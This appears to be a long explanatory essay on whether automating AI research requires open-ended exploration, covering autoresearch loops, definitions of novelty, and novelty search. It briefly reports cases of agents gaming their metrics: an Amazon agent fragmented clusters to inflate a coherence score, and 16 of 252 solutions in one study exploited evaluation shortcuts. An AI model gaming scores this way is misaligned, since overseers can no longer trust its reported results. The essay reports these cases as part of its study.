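# Open-endedness and novelty generation as requirements for automating AI research

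## Automating AI research and the question of new directions

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work that people do to improve AI: choosing what to study, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Companies have already automated part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of language models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its target of a "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* defines this as a system that can finish clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

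Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on automating AI research. The predicted mechanism is a feedback loop. AI research now moves at the pace of the people who do it. If an AI system could do their work, a developer could run many copies of it, the copies would build a better system, and the better system would do the next round of research faster. In the full version, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic expects that the supply of computing power would then determine how fast research moves.

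The feedback loop closes only if the system can do every step that progress depends on, and it may not be able to choose research directions. Researchers who study open-endedness (roughly, a process's capacity to keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from) hold that finding new directions differs from optimising a set objective, and that a fixed objective can block the route to the best results. If they are right about AI research, a system that excels at optimisation could still leave the most important part of the work to people.

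### The research loop

A research project runs in a loop. A researcher chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, interprets the result and decides what to do next, which may be another experiment or a different question. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a very simple automated version of this loop called autoresearch.

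Karpathy gave an AI coding agent the script that trains a small language model, about 630 lines of Python, and told it to lower the model's loss. The loss here is the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the script, forms a hypothesis (a different learning rate, say, or a deeper network), edits the code, trains for about five minutes and checks the new loss. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen, and otherwise reverts it and tries something else. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a cut of just under 3%. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports a longer run in which the agent completed 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

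The loss here is the objective, the fixed measure that a search tries to improve. The research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reads the results in a loop. Its scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. In autoresearch, the scaffold is little more than a text file of instructions, a log of past attempts and a way to undo an edit. The program that computes the loss is a verifier because it scores each attempt automatically.

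The verifier fully scores only the running of the experiment, by whether the code works and what loss it reaches. It scores a hypothesis only indirectly, through the code that tests it, so a good idea with a bug in it looks the same as a bad idea. It covers interpretation in part. A rerun can show whether an improvement was luck, but no program in the loop checks the agent's explanation of why the change helped, which is what a researcher would want to apply to the next model. The verifier can't score the decision about what to do next when the agent has to make it, because whether ten more runs on the same idea are worth the money depends on results nobody has yet. The choice of question is outside the loop entirely, since Karpathy made it before the first run.

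Where no verifier exists, developers need another way to judge proposals, and the results are less reliable. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone off on a detour, and showed various Claude models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this selection favours the models, because the researcher had made a mistake at every one of these moments. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of comparisons.

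These comparisons are about research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Anthropic also includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It considers research taste an area where people have an advantage for now.

### Lowering a number and choosing another one

Agents have improved very fast on tasks with a fixed objective. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the training run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparison between models is more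 informative than the absolute figures. Karpathy concludes more broadly from his own results that an agent swarm can take on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

It is less clear that such work requires a researcher. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older practice of using a program to search for good training settings and model designs. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, since a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026) compared the two approaches on the autoresearch task itself. Letting the model edit the code freely was the only pure language-model method that could compete with classical search, which supports Karpathy's point about arbitrary code. But it did not beat the best classical methods, even with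 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though stronger models have appeared since.

A person working on the same 630 lines might stop trying to lower the loss and ask how it changes as the model grows. They would train a series of models of different sizes and plot loss against size. Most of those models would score worse than the current best one, and Karpathy's loop would revert all of those. The researcher has chosen to study the slope of a curve instead of the height of a single point, and they can't judge that choice by how low any one model's loss is.

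People who build research agents usually write instructions that rule out such a change. The agent prompt in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which follows Karpathy's pattern, sets a single metric with the words "The ONLY metric is" and orders the agent to revert anything worse. The instructions in *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) address the agent as an AI scientist and tell it to hill-climb the metrics in its task description, which means to keep taking whichever step raises the score.

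*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) examines another problem with a frozen metric, the gap between what people meant and what they wrote down. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Amazon, where a team ran the loop for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books. One system sorted books into nested clusters, and its agent had to raise a coherence score, a weighted average of how similar the books within a cluster are. The agent found that it could easily raise the score by making more and finer clusters. The deeper levels of the resulting hierarchy broke up into single books, which made it useless, so people had to restrict the number of levels and add a measure of usability. Even then, none of the system's 15 runs met all three of the team's targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude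 that the targets conflict, so no amount of tuning would meet them all.

The team calls the underlying failure metric fixation, meaning that the agent optimises the measure it has and never questions whether it is the right one. The loop still achieved a coherence score 2.1 times better than the hand-tuned baseline, by the team's estimate. The agent was not allowed to change the evaluator, so the case doesn't show whether it could have proposed a better measure if asked. Still, a conflict among the targets should lead a researcher to reconsider the question, and here the people had to draw that conclusion themselves.

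Work towards a fixed objective can still produce new ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set validation loss in the shortest time. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorted the contest's 77 records by how deep the idea behind each one was. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), which developers later used for much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Four records up to April 2026 are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rates all four as shallow to moderate, with ideas that came from existing work. It warns against reading much into this, since recent human records look similar and nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents.

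### Two questions

Two questions follow, and they are easy to run together. Does automating AI research require open-ended exploration? And do today's language-model agents show it?

Automation would not necessarily stall if agents couldn't find new research directions. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research enormously while people supplied the few new directions it needs. Agents might also explore very well in a field where patient optimisation would have reached the same results, which would make their ability useful but unnecessary. Even if exploration is necessary and agents can do it, progress could still slow down for lack of computing power or data from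 real-world experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. This is evidence, from a sample of two, about what agents could do in mid-2026, but it cannot show how much AI progress needs open-ended research. In a companion essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the same team doubt that hill-climbing alone will lead to explosive progress. They offer this as their view and leave open whether the weakness they found is on the critical path.

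Some of the confusion comes from the word "open-ended". Kirgis and colleagues use it for research that no verifier can score, but people still gave their agents the question. The same was true of an April 2026 Anthropic project that the company also calls open-ended. Claude agents designed every experiment on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one, and they closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. In open-endedness research, the term has a broader meaning: a process that keeps generating new things and, ideally, new problems. An agent could therefore do well at open-ended research in Kirgis's sense without posing any questions of its own.

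Whether research agents need to explore new directions also depends on how much of the work a developer wants to automate. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but OpenAI stresses that people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. A laboratory like that doesn't need agents that explore, because its people do. The need becomes pressing in forecasts where people are no longer involved in the research.

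### Where the idea came from

Open-endedness began as a puzzle about evolution. Life on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years, and researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds, wanted a program that would do the same. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes worlds built for this purpose, such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, whose inhabitants range from pieces of computer code to simulated creatures. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics" to measure how open-ended such a world is. Geb passed the highest level of that test, but these worlds still visibly fell far short of nature, and researchers began to debate what "open-endedness" means. In evolutionary computation, a neighbouring field that breeds candidate solutions to a given problem, algorithms stopped producing anything new once they found a solution or got stuck. Kenneth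 Stanley and Joel Lehman responded with novelty search, which selects candidates for being different from earlier ones and ignores the objective.

Machine learning took up these ideas slowly. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) described them as only "beginning to influence the ML community", and *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) appeared four years later. By then the field's founders had moved into companies. Stanley had written *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) with Lehman, which Tech Brew (2025) describes as extending the work on novelty search into something like a philosophy of life. He worked at Uber and led an open-endedness team at OpenAI, and since 2025 he has built another team, now nine people, at Lila Sciences, a startup with automated laboratories. Jeff Clune, a longtime collaborator, cofounded Recursive Superintelligence,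 which applies open-endedness to self-improving AI. These details come from *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile from Lila Sciences, which has an interest in the field seeming important. In the same profile, team member Thomas Sheppard nonetheless thinks that "transformative creativity" in algorithms probably needs another breakthrough.

### The order of the steps

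Both questions depend on what counts as a new direction, so the definition comes first. The next topic is methods for finding new directions: searching without a fixed objective, keeping an archive of different good solutions, running such searches with language models, and noticing anomalies, which are results that contradict a prediction. The evidence on present agents follows. It includes measurements of how new their research ideas are, tests of whether they explore during long tasks, and checks on claims of original discovery. The question of whether automating AI research requires finding new directions comes after that, because the answer depends partly on where past advances in AI came from. The last topic is what further evidence would settle the matter.

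## Defining what counts as a new direction

A program that prints random characters keeps producing things nobody has seen before, so researchers needed a stricter meaning of "new". Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They define a system as open-ended from an observer's perspective if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Both terms describe how well the observer can predict that sequence.

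### The definition in full

A system S produces a sequence of artefacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which can be any outputs, such as designs, programs or papers. An observer O builds a statistical model of the sequence. After seeing the first t artefacts, the observer uses this model, X̂ₜ, to predict a later artefact X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system need not act to raise or lower this loss.

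The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

The formula means that if the observer stops learning at any time t, then for any later artefact T there is a still later artefact, T′, that the observer would predict less accurately than T. E is the expected value, which averages over any randomness in the system's output.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ between t and T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

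Here the artefact T stays fixed and the amount of history varies. An observer who has watched for longer, up to t′ instead of t, must predict T better.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a research laboratory whose artefacts are its papers. The observer is a research student at another laboratory. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, so the work is novel. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next one. The student probably doesn't care which font a paper uses, so they choose a loss that counts only errors about things they want to learn. The observer has to fix the loss before seeing the system, because otherwise they could ignore its output and find novelty in things they had made up.

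This form of learnability is very demanding, since a single misleading paper that worsened the student's predictions would violate it. The paper therefore suggests a weaker version, in which the probability that a longer history fails to help is below some small δ.

### Noise, a finished search and move 37

Random noise is the standard test case. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Hughes argued in a talk that a noisy television is novel but useless. The formal definition instead excludes it because it stops being novel. If every pixel is random, the observer can't predict the next frame but can learn how often each pixel value comes up. The noise is learnable until their model matches the true odds. After that, every frame is equally hard to predict on average, whereas novelty requires later frames to be harder.

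Hughes and colleagues give an example of something novel but not learnable, in which someone keeps switching a television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch can surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The distinction between novelty and learnability matters for research agents. An agent that drew random pairs of techniques from a fixed list could make thousands of proposals without repeating itself, but an observer who had worked out the procedure would find none of them novel.

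Not every definition has a learnability condition. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud et al., 2023) requires only that the process will always eventually produce something else the observer considers new. Under this definition, a television that keeps switching channels would be open-ended to an observer who considered each channel new.

A search that has converged fails the novelty condition. If an autoresearch loop has run out of improvements and returns the same script every night, the observer soon predicts it perfectly. The observer got this good because the earlier scripts were learnable. Read strictly, the second inequality also fails from then on, because there is no prediction error left to reduce.

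Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the usual example of something both novel and learnable. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, against convention. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) gives the chance of a person playing that move as one in ten thousand, based on records of human games. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that people had not known of the move or anticipated it.

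A single move can't satisfy the definition, because the definition compares members of a sequence. Hughes and colleagues instead treat the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that AlphaGo produced during training as the artefacts. These policies played winning moves that experts would rarely choose, and people raised their win rate against AlphaGo by studying its play. Training kept producing policies that could beat even someone who had learned from the earlier ones.

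AlphaGo's objective was always to win. The definition places no condition on objectives, so it doesn't by itself imply that a fixed objective prevents open-endedness. But AlphaGo trained against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, while autoresearch has no target that gets harder as it improves. Go's rules also kept the search manageable. Hughes and colleagues doubt that this kind of self-play could by itself discover science that combines distant fields. An open-ended system may also leave parts of its field unexplored. Other researchers found simple strategies, learnable by amateurs, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo.

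### The observer and the time span

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaZero's policies novel. An average player would find them novel early in AlphaZero's training, but eventually couldn't work out how to improve by studying them. The policies would then no longer be learnable for that player, even if an expert were still learning from them.

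Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long an observer watches it. Hughes and colleagues call this limited period τ, and a system can be open-ended up to τ but not beyond it. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training, but novelty then began to level off because of limits in the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. The observer's memory is another limit. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order keeps finding new things that earlier articles help them understand, until they start to forget those articles.

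In 2024 Hughes and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that language models were not open-ended. Developers typically train a model on a fixed dataset, so its output would eventually stop surprising an observer who could model that dataset. A person can't remember that much, so the model may still seem open-ended to them on a broad subject. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context, the text it is currently working from, if something outside the model checked whether the new combinations were valid. This exception could apply to research agents, which read the results of their own experiments.

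The observer judging a research agent should be a researcher who knows the field, and should watch the agent for longer than one impressive run.

### New to whom, and worth what

Reviewers usually judge one proposal at a time, and they have to decide whom it is new to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who had them (P-creativity, for psychological) and ideas that are new to humanity (H-creativity, for historical). If an agent independently rediscovers a published method, the method is new to the agent but not to the literature. When the agent is a language model, it is hard to establish even that the method is new to the agent, because it may have been in the training data.

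Newness to the literature is easier to check, but only approximately. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) compares each machine-generated theory with the papers that the system retrieved for that query, because comparing it with the whole literature is impractical. The paper calls this "qualified novelty". A theory can pass the check and still repeat a paper that the retrieval missed. Embedding-based scores, which convert texts into numbers and measure the distance between them, also depend on which papers are in the comparison.

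An idea can be new to everyone and still be worthless, so Boden's full definition of creativity requires ideas to be new, surprising and valuable, as *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. The value of AlphaGo's Move 37 was clear by the end of the game, but the value of a research idea can take much longer to establish. Cao and Yang call this problem the verifier gap in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026). A drug candidate may need years of trials, but people know what would count as success. A new concept such as entropy is harder to judge, because much of its value lies in problems that nobody could state without it.

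A high score doesn't establish value either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 engineering and research tasks in June and July 2026. They examined the best of three solutions for each model and task, and 16 of these 252 solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation.

### A ladder of five rungs

A proposal can be new to the literature in different ways, so it helps to record which part is new. The five levels below range from changing a setting to posing a problem.

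1. Tuning a known method. The agent changes the settings and leaves the method alone, as when autoresearch tries another learning rate.
2. Recombination. Nobody has put these techniques together before, but each is already known and works much as published. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, make up an example: prompt a model to write out its reasoning, sample several answers and keep the most consistent one, and fine-tune the model on artificial reasoning examples.
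3. Known parts used through a task-specific insight. The parts are familiar, but standard approaches to the task don't suggest using them this way. Kimi K2.7 Code, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, had to predict the next frame of a video. It built its solution around optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image is moving.
4. A new method. At least one component has no precedent in the literature. Attention, which lets a network learn how much weight to give each part of its input, was a new method when researchers introduced it.
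5. A new question. The problem itself is new. The first researchers to ask how a language model's loss changes as the model grows, instead of how to lower it, were on this rung.

The boundaries are not always sharp. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sorts solutions into Tuned, Composed, Modified and Invented. These classes roughly match the ladder except for Modified, which covers solutions that change the structure of at least one borrowed component. That is more than recombination but less than a new method.

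A new question can occur without a new method, and vice versa. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a test of machine-generated research ideas, scores the problem and the method separately. On its five-point scale for problems, a routine extension of an existing problem earns a 2, a distinctly new and well-defined problem earns a 4, and a problem that defines an entirely new research area earns a 5. Under the rubric, judges should not reward a routine change of dataset, model or benchmark.

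Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used a language model to split AI-generated ideas into questions and methods. They found that only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question absent from the papers the ideas started from, and that most of the differences from earlier work were in the methods.

Boden's three types of creativity classify ideas differently from the ladder. Combinational creativity produces "unfamiliar combinations" of familiar ideas, in her words as quoted in *Universe of Thoughts* (2025). Exploratory creativity searches an existing space of ideas. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of the rules that define it. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational, and move 37 as exploratory because it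 followed the rules of Go.

Recombination is combinational creativity, and tuning is a modest kind of exploration. Using known parts through a new insight involves both. A new method or question is transformational only if it overturns one of its field's assumptions. The difference between exploring and transforming may be one of degree. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats it that way because biases, as well as hard rules, can limit a search. Move 37 fits this view, since it was always legal and only convention kept players from making it.

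*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents cannot approach transformational creativity, partly because their ready-made tools have the field's current assumptions built in. It also calls testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem, so this claim is hard to check. The ladder is easier to apply because a reviewer can compare a proposal's parts with published work.

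### The dispute over recombination

The most important boundary on the ladder is the one above recombination, because people disagree about whether anything below it is really new.

Cao and Yang distinguish searching a space of possibilities from changing the space itself, and they argue that the deepest advances introduce new concepts instead of new answers. For example, before anyone had the concept of number, five apples and five chairs had nothing obvious in common. In their view, current AI systems are very good at searching and recombining within a set of concepts that people supplied, but they rarely extend that set on their own.

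They also propose a formal test. Take a family of tasks and a fixed search budget. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within the budget, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length after adding a new concept π, and L(π) the length of the concept's own definition. The concept has to meet two conditions:

- L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), so the cost of defining the concept is less than what it saves across the whole family.
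- For some tasks, L(f) is infinite and L′(f) is finite, so problems that were out of reach become solvable.

Taken literally, the conditions overlap. If even one task is unsolvable without the new concept, the right-hand sum is infinite, so the first inequality holds whenever the concept makes every task solvable. The underlying idea is still clear, that a new concept has to be useful many times and has to make previously unsolvable problems solvable.

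The best argument for counting recombination as real novelty is that human experts produced almost no other kind when given the same sort of task as AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn asked 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to reach the highest score they could on a set problem within 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Of the experts' submissions, 72% were recombinations, 20% were tuning, 8% modified a component and none was an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 submissions from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found no inventions.

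This comparison has limits. The problems were fixed in advance and a week or less was too short to show that most new concepts worked, so the experts had little reason to attempt one. The labelling was also done by a language model, which could search the web for precedents. The result shows that recombination is normal expert work on a set problem, but not that a whole field could advance on recombination alone.

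Recombination is easier to defend by Cao and Yang's own test. They acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program that solves small programming tasks, already does a limited version of what they want. It finds fragments of code that recur in its solutions, turns them into reusable functions and solves later tasks with the enlarged library. Each function is a combination of existing parts, yet it can shorten many solutions and let the program solve harder tasks within its search budget. Cao and Yang object that DreamCoder works in a narrow formal setting where people supply both the tasks and the evaluator. That limits how far the example generalizes, but it doesn't sharply separate combining old parts from creating a new concept.

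The disagreement therefore depends largely on what a combination lets people do afterwards. If they can use it to solve a whole family of problems they couldn't solve before, it meets Cao and Yang's standard, however old its parts are. If it only raises the score on one task, it is new to the literature but has opened no new direction. Li and colleagues, like Jaffe and Sherburn, classified solutions by their parts, so neither group's counts can separate the two cases.

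## Searching without a fixed objective

A combination of techniques that eventually makes a whole family of problems solvable may not improve the score when someone first tries it. A search that keeps only what raises its objective score discards that combination along with the real failures. Open-endedness researchers call such a result a stepping stone because it makes a later, better result reachable, whether or not it scores well itself. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search is designed to keep stepping stones without having to recognise them.

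### Deception

A problem is deceptive when steps that raise the objective score lead away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube. To get free, the wearer first has to push them together, which looks like a setback.

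Lehman and Stanley's experiments use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. For these experiments they define deception more loosely, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm of this kind won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. This makes "deceptive" almost a synonym for "hard", so searching for the objective fails on deceptive problems almost by definition. The claims that need evidence are that another kind of search does better on these problems and that important problems are often deceptive.

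Programmers already had ways to deal with deception. An algorithm can protect unusual candidates from competition, or sometimes accept a change for the worse. Lehman and Stanley object that such methods still follow the objective and fail if it is misleading enough. A person can also break the task into steps of increasing difficulty, but only if they already know which steps lead to the goal.

### How novelty search works

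In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) replaced the objective with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is.

1. Choose a behaviour descriptor, the features by which the search decides how alike two candidates are. For a robot in a maze, this can be the point where it stops.
2. Run every candidate in the population and record its behaviour.
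3. Score each candidate by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive, the store of earlier candidates.
4. Select the candidates with the highest scores and make altered copies of them.
5. Add a candidate to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
6. Repeat with the new population. The search looks at the goal only to check whether a candidate has reached it.

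The score in step 3 is called sparseness:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the chosen measure of distance. A high ρ means few earlier candidates behaved similarly.

In an example with k = 3, the archive holds four robots that stopped at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (8,8), and the goal is at (2,9). Two new robots, A and B, stop at (2,2) and (8,2), and the search compares each only with the archive.

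| Robot | Distances to the three nearest | Sparseness | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2,2) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1.14 | 7 |
| B (8,2) | 6, 6.08, 7 | 6.36 | 9.22 |

If there is room for only one of them, a search that follows the objective keeps A because it is nearer the goal, while novelty search keeps B because three earlier robots stopped close to A and none stopped close to B. Whether keeping B helps depends on the walls. If a wall blocks the way up from A and the open route runs up the right-hand side, A's descendants will keep hitting the wall, while B's will already be at the start of the route. If the floor between A and the goal is open, keeping B wastes time.

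Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that novelty differs from an objective because it depends on where a search has been, not on where it should go. In the example, once B is in the archive, another robot that stops at (8,2) scores only 4.03, and once three archived robots have stopped there, the next one scores zero.

The archive stops the search from returning to behaviours it has already explored. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that earlier comparisons seem to favour archives over methods that consider only the current population. But the archive need not be complete. When Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs.

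A search that tried every possible controller would also find the goal eventually, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Lehman and Stanley reply that many different controllers drive a robot into the same corner, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers. Once the easy behaviours run out, any new behaviour has to be harder.

### Mazes and walking robots

In the main experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots through two mazes, both with dead ends near the goal. One version of the algorithm selected robots for stopping close to the goal, another for novelty, and a third at random. The versions were otherwise identical. Each version ran 40 times per maze, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

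| Selection | Medium maze solved | Mean evaluations | Hard maze solved | Mean evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. (A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3, which doesn't change this result.) Novelty search did far better than either, so aimless wandering doesn't explain its success. A lack of variety in the population doesn't alone explain why goal-based selection failed, because the underlying algorithm already protected unusual networks from competition.

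Lehman and Stanley then tried a harder task, making a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for selection by distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, against 6.8 metres for the best from selection by distance. Novelty search was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

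The gaits suggest why novelty search did better. A robot that lunges forward and falls covers some ground, so selection by distance favours it early on, and more than 40% of the distance-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search doesn't reward a robot for falling the way earlier ones did. Once the search has found enough ways to fall, staying upright counts as new, and 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

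Lehman and Stanley also ran each method ten times on each of 360 random mazes, in case their two hand-drawn mazes happened to favor novelty search. Novelty search solved significantly more of the random mazes than the other methods and made better use of extra generations. However, every method got worse as the shortest route to the goal got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with a shortest route above 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley took this as tentative support for the idea that, beyond some level of difficulty, no search starting from scratch can reliably reach a goal chosen in advance.

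### Picbreeder and the attempt to repeat it

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images after seven years. A user picked the images they liked from a set, and the program produced altered copies of those. Users could publish an image, and others could continue breeding from it. A small network of mathematical functions generated each image by computing the brightness of every point from its coordinates, so a symmetric function, for example, gave a symmetric picture.

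Individual users sometimes had a picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no objective. It still produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. One image, the Skull, took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The users who chose those shapes liked them for their own sake.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six Picbreeder images again on purpose. They used the same algorithm and kind of network as Picbreeder, but a program, instead of a person, selected the images that most resembled the target, point by point. They increased the population from 15 to 150 and did 20 runs per image, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

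| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded | Mean generations if successful | Functions in the network, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 6 and 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 and 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 10 and 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | none | 9 and none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | none | 25 and none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | none | 23 and none |

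The Skull's line of descent took about 1,100 images, at 15 per generation, while each failed attempt to re-create it went through 4.5 million. Even when runs succeeded, their networks were two to three times as large as the originals. Woolley and Stanley think the search built the picture in small pieces, because each piece raised the score, and never found the simple regularities behind the original.

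The experiment added a target but also replaced a person's eye with a crude comparison of points, so the comparison could explain the result. Woolley and Stanley checked that their comparison could guide a search by supplying the right network structure for the Simple image and leaving only its five connection weights to tune. In that test, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate comparison would do worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a program that measured resemblance better would be more likely to reject them. People who came to the site wanting a particular picture often left frustrated, which supports their argument.

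A bigger problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after someone had already found it, and nothing suggests that Picbreeder's users would find it a second time. They accept this and say that the real result is a steady supply of interesting images, not any one of them. That is a fair answer, but it narrows the finding. Exploring is the better choice for someone who would be happy with any striking picture, but neither method is reliable for someone who needs the Skull in particular. AI research includes both cases, because a developer may need a fix for one specific fault or may welcome any idea that makes models better.

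### The argument of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend these results to science, education and the arts. The following argument draws on both the book and their papers.

1. Any ambitious achievement depends on a series of stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones usually don't resemble the achievement, so nobody can pick them out in advance.
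3. An objective rewards whatever comes closest to the achievement by some measure.
4. Pursuing an ambitious objective therefore tends to throw away the stepping stones and lead to a dead end.
5. A search that keeps whatever is new or interesting collects stepping stones without knowing what they are for.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that the greatest achievements mostly come from exploring without a fixed objective. They acknowledge that people who explore this way may have to give up deciding beforehand what they will discover.

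The book's best-known example, described in a review on GreaterWrong, is the vacuum tube. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, which came out of research on electricity and radio waves. Someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would have been unlikely to start with them.

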